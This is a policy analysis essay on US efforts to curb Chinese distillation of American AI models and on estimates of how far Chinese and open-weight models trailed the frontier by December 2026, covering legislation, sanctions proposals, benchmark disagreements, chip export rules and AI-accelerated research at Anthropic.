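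In June the Commerce Department briefly applied export controls to the models themselves. Anthropic suspended access to Fable and Mythos to comply and restored it on July 1, after the department lifted the restrictions. The Atlantic Council writes that the government has since gone back to letting each company decide which customers are a risk.

The threats escalated after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft. The Commerce Department was still referring reporters to that statement on November 17, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no Entity List action over distillation as of mid-October, and the government does not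 appear to have announced any since. Zhipu AI has been on the list since January 2025, but for helping to modernize China's military.

Congress had still not passed the theft bill on November 15, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged it to do so. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills about chips to the annual defense act, but not the theft bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. If the theft bill does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A milder bill from October would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidance against distillation. It had gone only as far as a House committee when MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reported on it.

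### How broadly the House bill defines an attack

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) calls the forbidden conduct a "model extraction attack". In the version its sponsors introduced, this means extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorization, to train or improve another model, in any one of three ways:

- by getting around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
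- by using fraudulent or unauthorized credentials
- by breaking terms of service that forbid using the outputs to train another model

The third way requires no deception, so a foreign developer could open an account in its own name, pay its bills and still commit an attack. The bill also counts any foreign person who carries out such an attack as an "entity of concern", whatever country they live in. A Canadian university that repeated the Alpaca experiment with an American company's model could therefore qualify, though officials are unlikely to sanction it. The definition does not cover American developers.

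This gives private companies unusual power. If Anthropic tightened its terms, the US government could freeze foreigners' property for a wider range of conduct. Sokhansanj makes a similar complaint about contract terms in general, arguing that if every breach counts as theft, there is no limit to what the word can cover. The committee amended the bill before approving it, so the final text may be narrower.

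### Escalating penalties or narrower rules

In March 2026, Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* proposed penalties that increase until the developers stop distilling. Its main argument is that a distiller stands to gain a great deal and risks only its accounts, which it can replace within hours. It argues that better defenses slow distillation without making it risky, and that only a government can impose penalties large enough to deter it.

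| Step | What the government would do | What the step would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List | Rented chips abroad, and new subsidiaries that are not on the list |
| 2 | Stop American cloud companies from renting the three developers computing power for training, and freeze the property of people and proxy services involved | Foreign cloud companies |
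| 3 | Freeze all the developers' property, and threaten foreign suppliers with the same | Models that other Chinese developers have already built on theirs |

Each step would come with conditions for lifting it, such as a verifiable promise to shut down the false accounts. If the government started with full sanctions, it would have nothing more to threaten.

Zhipu AI's case gives some idea of what the first step, adding a company to the Entity List, can do. After nearly two years on the list, Zhipu is still one of China's leading developers, and Anthropic accuses it of distilling Claude during that time. The listing probably made its chips more expensive, but it didn't make distillation less attractive and may have made it more so, since training on a rival's answers is one way to make up for missing compute. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 limits Chinese companies'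 use of American chips abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), but it applies whether or not a company has distilled anything.

Sanctions on named companies also do not cover a second round of copying. Once Moonshot publishes a model's weights, any other developer can use whatever the model learned from Claude. Just Security acknowledges this problem but treats it as a reason to act sooner.

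Sokhansanj wants the government to act against the deception and leave the training alone. It could help companies spot false accounts, share what it knows about proxy services, and prosecute people who evade a ban. His main reason is that leading companies built their models from other people's books, software and research, and also learn from their users' conversations. If they could stop everyone else from learning from their models, he argues, a few companies with the most compute and data would become even more powerful. He cites Nathan Lambert, the researcher behind Interconnects, who says distillation helps people train smaller models, many of which are open. The Kratsios memo itself called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating them.

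He also argues that nobody knows how much distillation contributes to dangerous abilities, and that a government testing center should find out before Congress acts. As an example, he noted that DeepSeek had strong models although Anthropic had counted only 150,000 exchanges, but that example weakened in September, when Anthropic reported over 12 million in two weeks. His general point still holds. Just Security concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular developer, and it values the House bill partly because the bill would make the government investigate.

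The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest. Both want companies and the government to share information about distillers, and both think using false accounts may break the hacking law. Sokhansanj would prosecute such cases, while Just Security would start with trade restrictions and sanctions, because indictments of people in China are hard to enforce. They disagree mainly about whether to punish companies before that investigation is done, and about whether the government should care if a developer honestly pays for answers and then trains on them. I think Sokhansanj is right on the second point. A rule aimed at false identities would cover nearly all the campaigns Anthropic has described, without requiring anyone to decide who owns a model's outputs.

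### What a broad ban could do to other developers

A broad ban would probably affect academics first. University researchers built both Alpaca and the s1 reasoning model by training on a company's outputs, and outsiders learned a good deal from both about how imitation works. Companies have mostly tolerated such work, but a university's lawyers might not allow it if the law treated outputs as property.

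Small companies train on rivals' outputs because the alternative is to pay experts to write examples. Google and OpenAI can afford to do that, and they can also generate data with their own unreleased models. A start-up that had neither option and could not use rivals' outputs would fall further behind, so a rule meant to slow trailing Chinese developers would also slow American ones. Some American developers of open models also train on other companies' outputs. The few that publish their training data would be the easiest to catch, because anyone can search it for a rival's answers, while developers that keep their data private can do the same thing unnoticed.

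A property right in outputs could also apply to people who never collected any on purpose, because ordinary web pages now contain so many chatbot answers that any large pretraining set includes some. The House bill avoids this by covering only people who query a model. Sokhansanj worries more that if Congress defined distillation as trade secret theft in order to sanction Chinese companies, American companies could use the definition to sue each other.

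Sanctions would create work for companies uninvolved in distillation. Cloud companies would have to check whether customers belonged to a listed developer. Just Security adds that American companies with products built on Chinese open models might not know whether they could keep using them, because their license would come from a sanctioned company. It recommends grace periods and general permits.

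### The fight over Chinese open models

Kimi K3's release shifted the argument from copying to whether Americans should be allowed to use the model. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. Moonshot was denying that distillation explains K3's performance, but it could have both improved the architecture and trained on Claude's answers.

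On July 22, the day Kratsios accused Moonshot, more than 200 start-ups wrote to him and the commerce secretary, arguing that a ban on foreign models would weaken American start-ups and leave a few giants with a monopoly, The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reports. Two days later, 25 larger companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The signers accepted that open weights carry risks of their own but argued that banning them would drive innovation abroad, according to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. They also said that outsiders can find faults in an open model that they could not find in a closed one. By August 3, more than 270 organizations had signed, EconoTimes' *Technology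 Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports, citing Microsoft.

Many signers had money at stake. Microsoft sells access to open models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. On the other side, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, which undercut their prices, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. OpenAI had already signed the letter by then.

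The White House reportedly preferred to ban particular models on security grounds, and for the time being it did not ban K3. Restrictions have instead spread through government purchasing. The Department of Homeland Security has already excluded DeepSeek's technology from the systems of civilian federal agencies. On November 20 the Republican chairmen of two House committees proposed extending this to all Chinese models and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, all of which use Chinese models. They also concluded that no American open model matches the Chinese ones on both price and performance.

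A ban on using Chinese models would do little to stop Chinese developers from catching up. They would lose some customers but could keep training. The ban would most directly affect American companies like Anysphere, which used Kimi to build a competitive coding model without paying for pretraining. For these companies, Chinese open weights are one of the main ways to reach the frontier.

### China's threat of countermeasures

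China's commerce ministry answered Bessent on July 27 by promising "all necessary measures" against any action that caused real harm to Chinese interests. On September 9, the day after three US security agencies published their advisory, it threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as an excuse to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry did not say what the measures would be.

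American AI companies have few sales in China to lose, so Just Security expects Beijing to retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has before. The United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths, which manufacturers need for strong magnets. A penalty for copying chatbot answers could then cost carmakers and defense companies more than it costs Moonshot. This may be one reason the US government has considered sanctions for so long without imposing them, though it was also negotiating with China over trade throughout the period.

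At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned their Chinese counterparts that collecting models' outputs could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property, Khaleej Times reports. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. According to a US official, they said they were open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitments.

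## How large the lag was by December 2026

Estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese or open-weight models one to ten months behind the leaders. Most of the disagreement comes from which tests researchers chose and how they converted scores into months, though the gap also changed during the year.

### The estimates

The highest official figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing center. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier. The center treats models like students and tasks like exam questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

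p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

and CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then rescales ability so that 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 12.5 times the odds. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time.

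The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) covers only hacking. It reports that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 did as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. The institute also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

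Open models trailed closed models by about 4.4 months in the length of tasks they could complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The figure comes from a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. It used data from METR, which estimates the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy.

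Some independent writers have also estimated the lag. *How far behind are open models* measures, on each of 17 benchmarks, the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb estimates the lag from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. scaling01 used both that index and Epoch AI's to estimate the lag for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

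| Date | Source | Test | Models compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index | Best open and closed | 3 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | 16 benchmarks, some private | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index | Best open and closed | 4 |
| About May 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | 9 public benchmarks | Best open and closed | 4–6 |
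| About May 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | 8 private benchmarks | Best open and closed | 8–10 |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 4–7 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 and American models | 1.2–1.6 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Epoch AI's general index | Kimi K3 and American models | 4.4–5.3 |
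| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks | Best open and closed | 4.4 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Assembling furniture from photos | Best open and closed | 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 and closed models | 6–7 |

### How one model can be both two and eight months behind

Estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag vary widely across several of these studies. On the Artificial Analysis index, it matched a Claude model 2.2 months older, the smallest gap yaroslavvb has recorded. AISI put it five months behind on short hacking tasks and more than seven in simulated networks, while CAISI put it eight months behind overall. In DeepSeek's own tests, it matched models about two months old.

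The main difference is whether developers could see the tests in advance. V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, five points more than Claude Opus 4.6. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, it scored 44% to Opus 4.6's 60%. On a mostly private test of abstract reasoning, the scores were 46% and 63%. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand, so it did not choose them because V4 Pro did badly on them.

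A developer can do better on public tests without cheating. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on, and calls such tuning an industry standard. Leaders do it too, but they probably also have more varied data and more feedback from paying customers, so *How far behind are open models* says the gap on real work is likely even larger than on private tests.

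Private tests can also exaggerate the gap. OpenAI had access to some of the problems in one private mathematics benchmark, which may have raised its models' scores. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes makes a model perform slightly worse. This is unlikely to explain CAISI's result, since CAISI ran V4 Pro itself with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

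The estimated lag also depends on how an index weights its benchmarks. Agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, according to scaling01, and Kimi K3 was especially good at those. Epoch AI's index uses estimates of each benchmark's difficulty instead of fixed weights. That difference alone increased K3's estimated lag from about a month and a half to about five months, though its score on Epoch AI's index was preliminary.

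Epoch AI's own figures support more than one estimate of the lag. Its four-month estimate depends on its lenient rule for counting models as level. The average gap was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, gaining eight points takes about seven months. Epoch AI and CAISI therefore disagree much less than their estimates of four and eight months suggest.

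### Old scores and unreleased models

A lag in months can also be long when the difference in ability is small. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes December 2024 as the first time open models closed the gap, because DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5. yaroslavvb counts V3 as the widest gap on record, at 9.8 months. Both can be right, because OpenAI had spent much of 2024 making GPT-4 cheaper and faster instead of smarter, so a model could be many months behind and only slightly worse. By then, OpenAI's o1 had opened a new gap in reasoning, which DeepSeek's R1 narrowed in January 2025.

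The studies also disagree about the trend. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. AISI found that it shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. CAISI's charts showed Chinese models losing ground, while the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady gap, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out in May. Trends may differ between hacking, mathematics and office work, and a single strong release can shift any of them.

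All these estimates use release dates, which can be some time after a model was finished. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. Selected customers got it on April 7, and the company released a model of the same class to everyone on June 9. A lag measured from general release would therefore miss about three and a half months of Anthropic's lead. Chinese models can also be released late. Zhipu AI, for example, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

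Followers will also take longer to match a new American model than one might infer from these backward-looking figures. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview between late December 2026 and early March 2027, nearly nine to eleven months after its April launch. In the same analysis, scaling01 estimated that K3 was only about five months behind. Both estimates are consistent with the method used, because Mythos Preview was a large jump that Chinese models had not begun to match by July.

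### The narrowing in July and the widening by November

Kimi K3 came out on July 16 and ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index. It matched Claude Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make calculations run fast on AI chips. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* quotes an executive who predicted that the gap would soon disappear. By mid-September K3 had fallen to ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's company, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

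| Date | Leading model | Leading Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 17 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | Kimi K3: 57 | 3 |
| August | Claude Opus 5: 63 | Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: 60 | 3 |
| Mid-September, new version of the index | Claude Fable 5.1: 53 | Kimi K3: 44 | 9 |
| Late November | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | 18 |

The November scores come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The sixfold increase since July overstates the real change, because Artificial Analysis replaced some of the index's tests in September. K3's score fell 16 points between August and September, mostly or entirely for that reason. One of the new tests measures how often a model makes things up, and Chinese models do worse on it.

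If the index did not change again between September and November, the leader gained 12 points in that time and the best Chinese model gained three. Tom's Hardware dates the change only to "recent weeks", so there may have been another revision. The gap probably did widen, but the index cannot show by how much.

LiveBench, another collection of tests, showed the opposite in early October. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Bloomberg Intelligence, which did the analysis, had put the gap at 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. But a percentage gap shrinks when leaders approach a test's maximum, even if they are improving in ways the test can't measure. This result also predates Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.2.

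Two widely repeated figures for the November gap do not measure how far behind Chinese models were in general ability. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months covered only hacking, though Tom's Hardware described it as a gap in intelligence. The headline's "up to nine months" is close to an estimate from inside DeepSeek of what would happen if American companies blocked distillation completely. Chinese models were probably further behind in November than in July, when the better estimates for K3 were around five months.

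### Whether the defenses are slowing followers

SBS's *"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체* summarized in Korean a report by The Information, which interviewed researchers, founders and investors. One researcher at a large Chinese company said "we're finished" and added that many colleagues wanted to leave AI training. Staff at several companies said it had become almost impossible to extract the full reasoning of the best American models. This fits Anthropic's claim that the amount of reasoning distillers collect has fallen by 90 to 99%.

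Developers described several defenses they had run into since September. When a question looks like part of an attempt at distillation, American models may answer in less depth or pass it to a weaker model. Some OpenAI models give worse answers to an account that asks too many questions in an hour. One researcher suspected that newer GPT and Claude models use slightly unusual words as a kind of watermark.

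According to one source, people at DeepSeek put the current gap at three to six months and thought it could grow to nine if distillation became impossible. If they are right, access to American models saves DeepSeek three to six months. Followers' estimates of how much distillation helps them are rare, but this is one person's account of an internal guess, and nobody has said how DeepSeek's staff arrived at it.

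The defenses have not stopped distillation. Kimi K3.1 Pro and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to a report by The Information cited in The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to use, Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta, according to a Reuters report summarized in GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026). Google's and Meta's models are close to the frontier, and the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Until Google and Meta have equally strong defenses, Moonshot may therefore lose little by switching.

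Some followers are also changing what they ask American models for. An employee at one company described giving the same question to an American model and the company's own model, then having the American model find and correct the faults in the company model's answer. This method doesn't require access to the American model's hidden reasoning. It also helps with mistakes the American model would never make, because it corrects the follower's own attempts.

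K3.1 Pro's score is some evidence against the view that distillation determines the lag. Moonshot reportedly trained it on a frontier model's outputs, yet it was 18 points behind the leader a month later. It might have been even further behind without those outputs, but something else probably helped widen the lag.

### Rented chips as a rival explanation

The US Commerce Department's rule of November 19 requires foreign data centers to get a license before renting Chinese companies more computing power than 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. That is a low limit for a frontier developer. Training DeepSeek's V3, a much smaller model than Kimi K3, took 2.8 million chip-hours on similar chips, which would take about five months on 750 H100s.

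Zhipu AI planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times. One person familiar with the matter blamed better defenses against distillation for part of the delay, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. It released K2 in July 2025, then K2.5 in January and K3 in July 2026, but K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. The company has already dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, SBS reports.

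The rule came too late to explain much of the gap in November. Moonshot had already released K3.1 Pro in October, and some existing data centers have until February 17, 2027, to get permission to continue. Older restrictions on chip exports had limited Chinese developers all along, including in July, when the gap looked small.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that defenses against distillation should hurt the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that go into intermediate releases, while limits on rented chips should hurt the large pretraining runs that new flagship models need. Paul Triolo, a consultant, added that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centers than other Chinese developers do.

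| Possible cause | What would slow down first | Who would fall behind most | When it could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenses against distillation | Updates to existing models, especially in coding and agentic tasks | Developers that relied most on American outputs | September 2026, when the defenses became stricter |
| Limits on rented chips | New flagships | Moonshot and Alibaba | Late November 2026, with more effect after February |
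| Faster progress by leaders | Nothing, because followers would keep improving at their old pace | All followers, including those outside China | Late 2025 |

Mistral would be a useful comparison, since it trails the frontier but can buy Nvidia chips freely. If Mistral and the Chinese developers all fall further behind at the same rate, neither the chip rule nor defenses aimed at China can be the main reason. Comparing skills would also help, because losing access to American outputs should hurt agentic coding, where good substitutes are scarce, more than mathematics, where open-weight models already produce good training data.

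The evidence from Zhipu AI is mixed on whether defenses against distillation slowed its progress. On November 23 it released GLM-5.4, an update to an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. An improved update would be surprising if the defenses had crippled the later stages of training. But the delayed GLM-5.5 was in trouble before the chip rule took effect, and the source specifically mentioned distillation. A flagship model needs both pretraining and fine-tuning, so the chip rule and the distillation defenses could each delay it.

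Chinese companies hope to replace the rented chips with domestic ones. Alibaba's chief executive said in November that domestic chips would support all its training, and MiniMax's chief executive told staff that the company would adopt Huawei's and Alibaba's chips faster. But China's largest chipmaker can't buy the best manufacturing equipment. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT will perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the switch to domestic chips could later make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

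The table's third cause, faster progress by leaders, fits the timing best. The leaders may also have had better models in July than they had released. At the time, scaling01 argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their strongest models because of legal uncertainty, and that K3 would not have seemed close if they had released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. The companies released both models within two months. If scaling01 was right, the gap narrowed less in July than it appeared to, and some of the later widening came from leaders releasing models they already had.

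### When AI speeds up its owner's research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, is the best evidence that a leader is moving faster. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to about two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

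According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered that figure very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff mostly used the models as assistants. In informal polls, they estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. A person can write code much faster without the company's research speeding up by the same amount.

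METR thought, based on the index and other evidence, that the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index contains tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this.

The models behind much of this acceleration are unreleased. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still claim that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The internal models make that claim much harder to defend. Because they are unreleased, a follower could keep pace with Anthropic's public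 models for a while even as it fell further behind the internal ones.

The evidence that Anthropic removed from the assessment included most of what METR found most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a founder of Anthropic, said publishing what drives the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". If McCandlish is right about the risk, at least some of the speed-up comes from methods that others could copy without having Anthropic's models. OpenAI and Google would probably gain most, because they already have strong internal models and plenty of chips.

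Suppose a follower is five months behind a leader when AI doubles the leader's pace. The table compares three such followers, measuring progress in months at the leader's old pace, starting when the leader speeds up. The first copies each advance, including the faster research methods, exactly five months late. The second gets no benefit from AI in its research. The third becomes 50% faster when it reaches the level at which the leader sped up.

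| | After 12 months: progress | After 12 months: lag | After 24 months: progress | After 24 months: lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 24 | – | 48 | – |
| Follower that copies everything | 14 | 5 | 38 | 5 |
| Follower with no speed-up | 7 | 8.5 | 19 | 14.5 |
| Follower that speeds up by half | 10.5 | 6.75 | 28.5 | 9.75 |

The first follower stays five months behind, but those five months now equal ten months of progress at the leader's old pace. The other two fall further behind every month, and their lags would grow faster if the leader's pace kept rising instead of doubling once.

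This kind of acceleration could move the leader ahead faster than followers could catch up by any route. A paper held back for six months would be as out of date as one held back for a year at the previous pace. A researcher who left Anthropic would take useful knowledge to a rival but lose access to the internal models that helped produce it. Open-weight models would be further behind the frontier by the time anyone could build on them. Training on public outputs would still help a follower, but the leader would be using better models that the follower couldn't query. Followers would still produce good models by copying, but those models wouldn't be close to the leader's best.

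### Followers can speed up too

Chinese developers say that their own models are accelerating their research, as The Decoder noted in May. Kimi K3's skill at writing kernels, for example, could speed up research because faster kernels let a company with few chips run more experiments. Followers can also use American models for programming, as Alibaba did with Claude. A follower can benefit from any model good enough to take over a large share of the work, even if it isn't the best in the world.

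Some trends even favor the followers. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued from a lag of 4.4 months, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But extrapolations like this depend heavily on the measure. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on Epoch AI's.

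The leaders also improve at different rates. By scaling01's calculation, OpenAI's score on Epoch AI's index had been rising by 14.3 points a year, only slightly faster than Moonshot's at 13.8. Anthropic's had been rising by 18 to 25, depending on whether the calculation included Mythos Preview. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and a speed-up there could widen Anthropic's lead over OpenAI as well as Moonshot.

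Compute is the main reason to doubt that followers will get the same benefit. AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to test their ideas. A company with ten times as many chips can run many more copies of its model and test more of their ideas, so equally good models could speed up the leader's research more than the follower's. This advantage would matter less if research depended mainly on a few good ideas rather than many experiments.

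### How the lead affects arguments about slowing down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He said any slowdown within democracies would be "limited by the lead" their companies have over authoritarian countries, mainly China, because a longer one would let Chinese projects pull ahead. By this reasoning, an eight-month lag would leave more time for safety work than a four-month lag.

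If American companies stopped and a follower continued at their former pace, the follower would catch up in four months in one case and eight in the other. If they slowed to half speed, catching up would take eight or sixteen months. These figures are probably too low, because a follower would have fewer new models and papers to learn from once the leaders slowed down. Catching up with the leaders' unreleased models would take longer still. However, others would find it hard to plan around a slowdown if the leaders didn't disclose how far ahead they were internally.

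People draw opposite conclusions from the same gap. After K3's release, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that Chinese progress left no room for regulation that slowed American companies. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, often heard in Washington that stricter chip controls and defenses against distillation would increase the American lead and so make a slowdown easier. Nobody had a clear answer when Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, and without one, any lead can seem too small to risk by slowing down.

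One proposal for increasing the lead is to let AI speed up American research further. That may well work, but this kind of acceleration is also a reason people want to slow down.

The lag matters for security even if nobody slows down, because it gives defenders time to prepare before others can run models that match a leader's hacking abilities without safeguards. AISI's estimate would give them four to seven months. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. The model did this even though it was six or seven months behind the best closed models at hacking.
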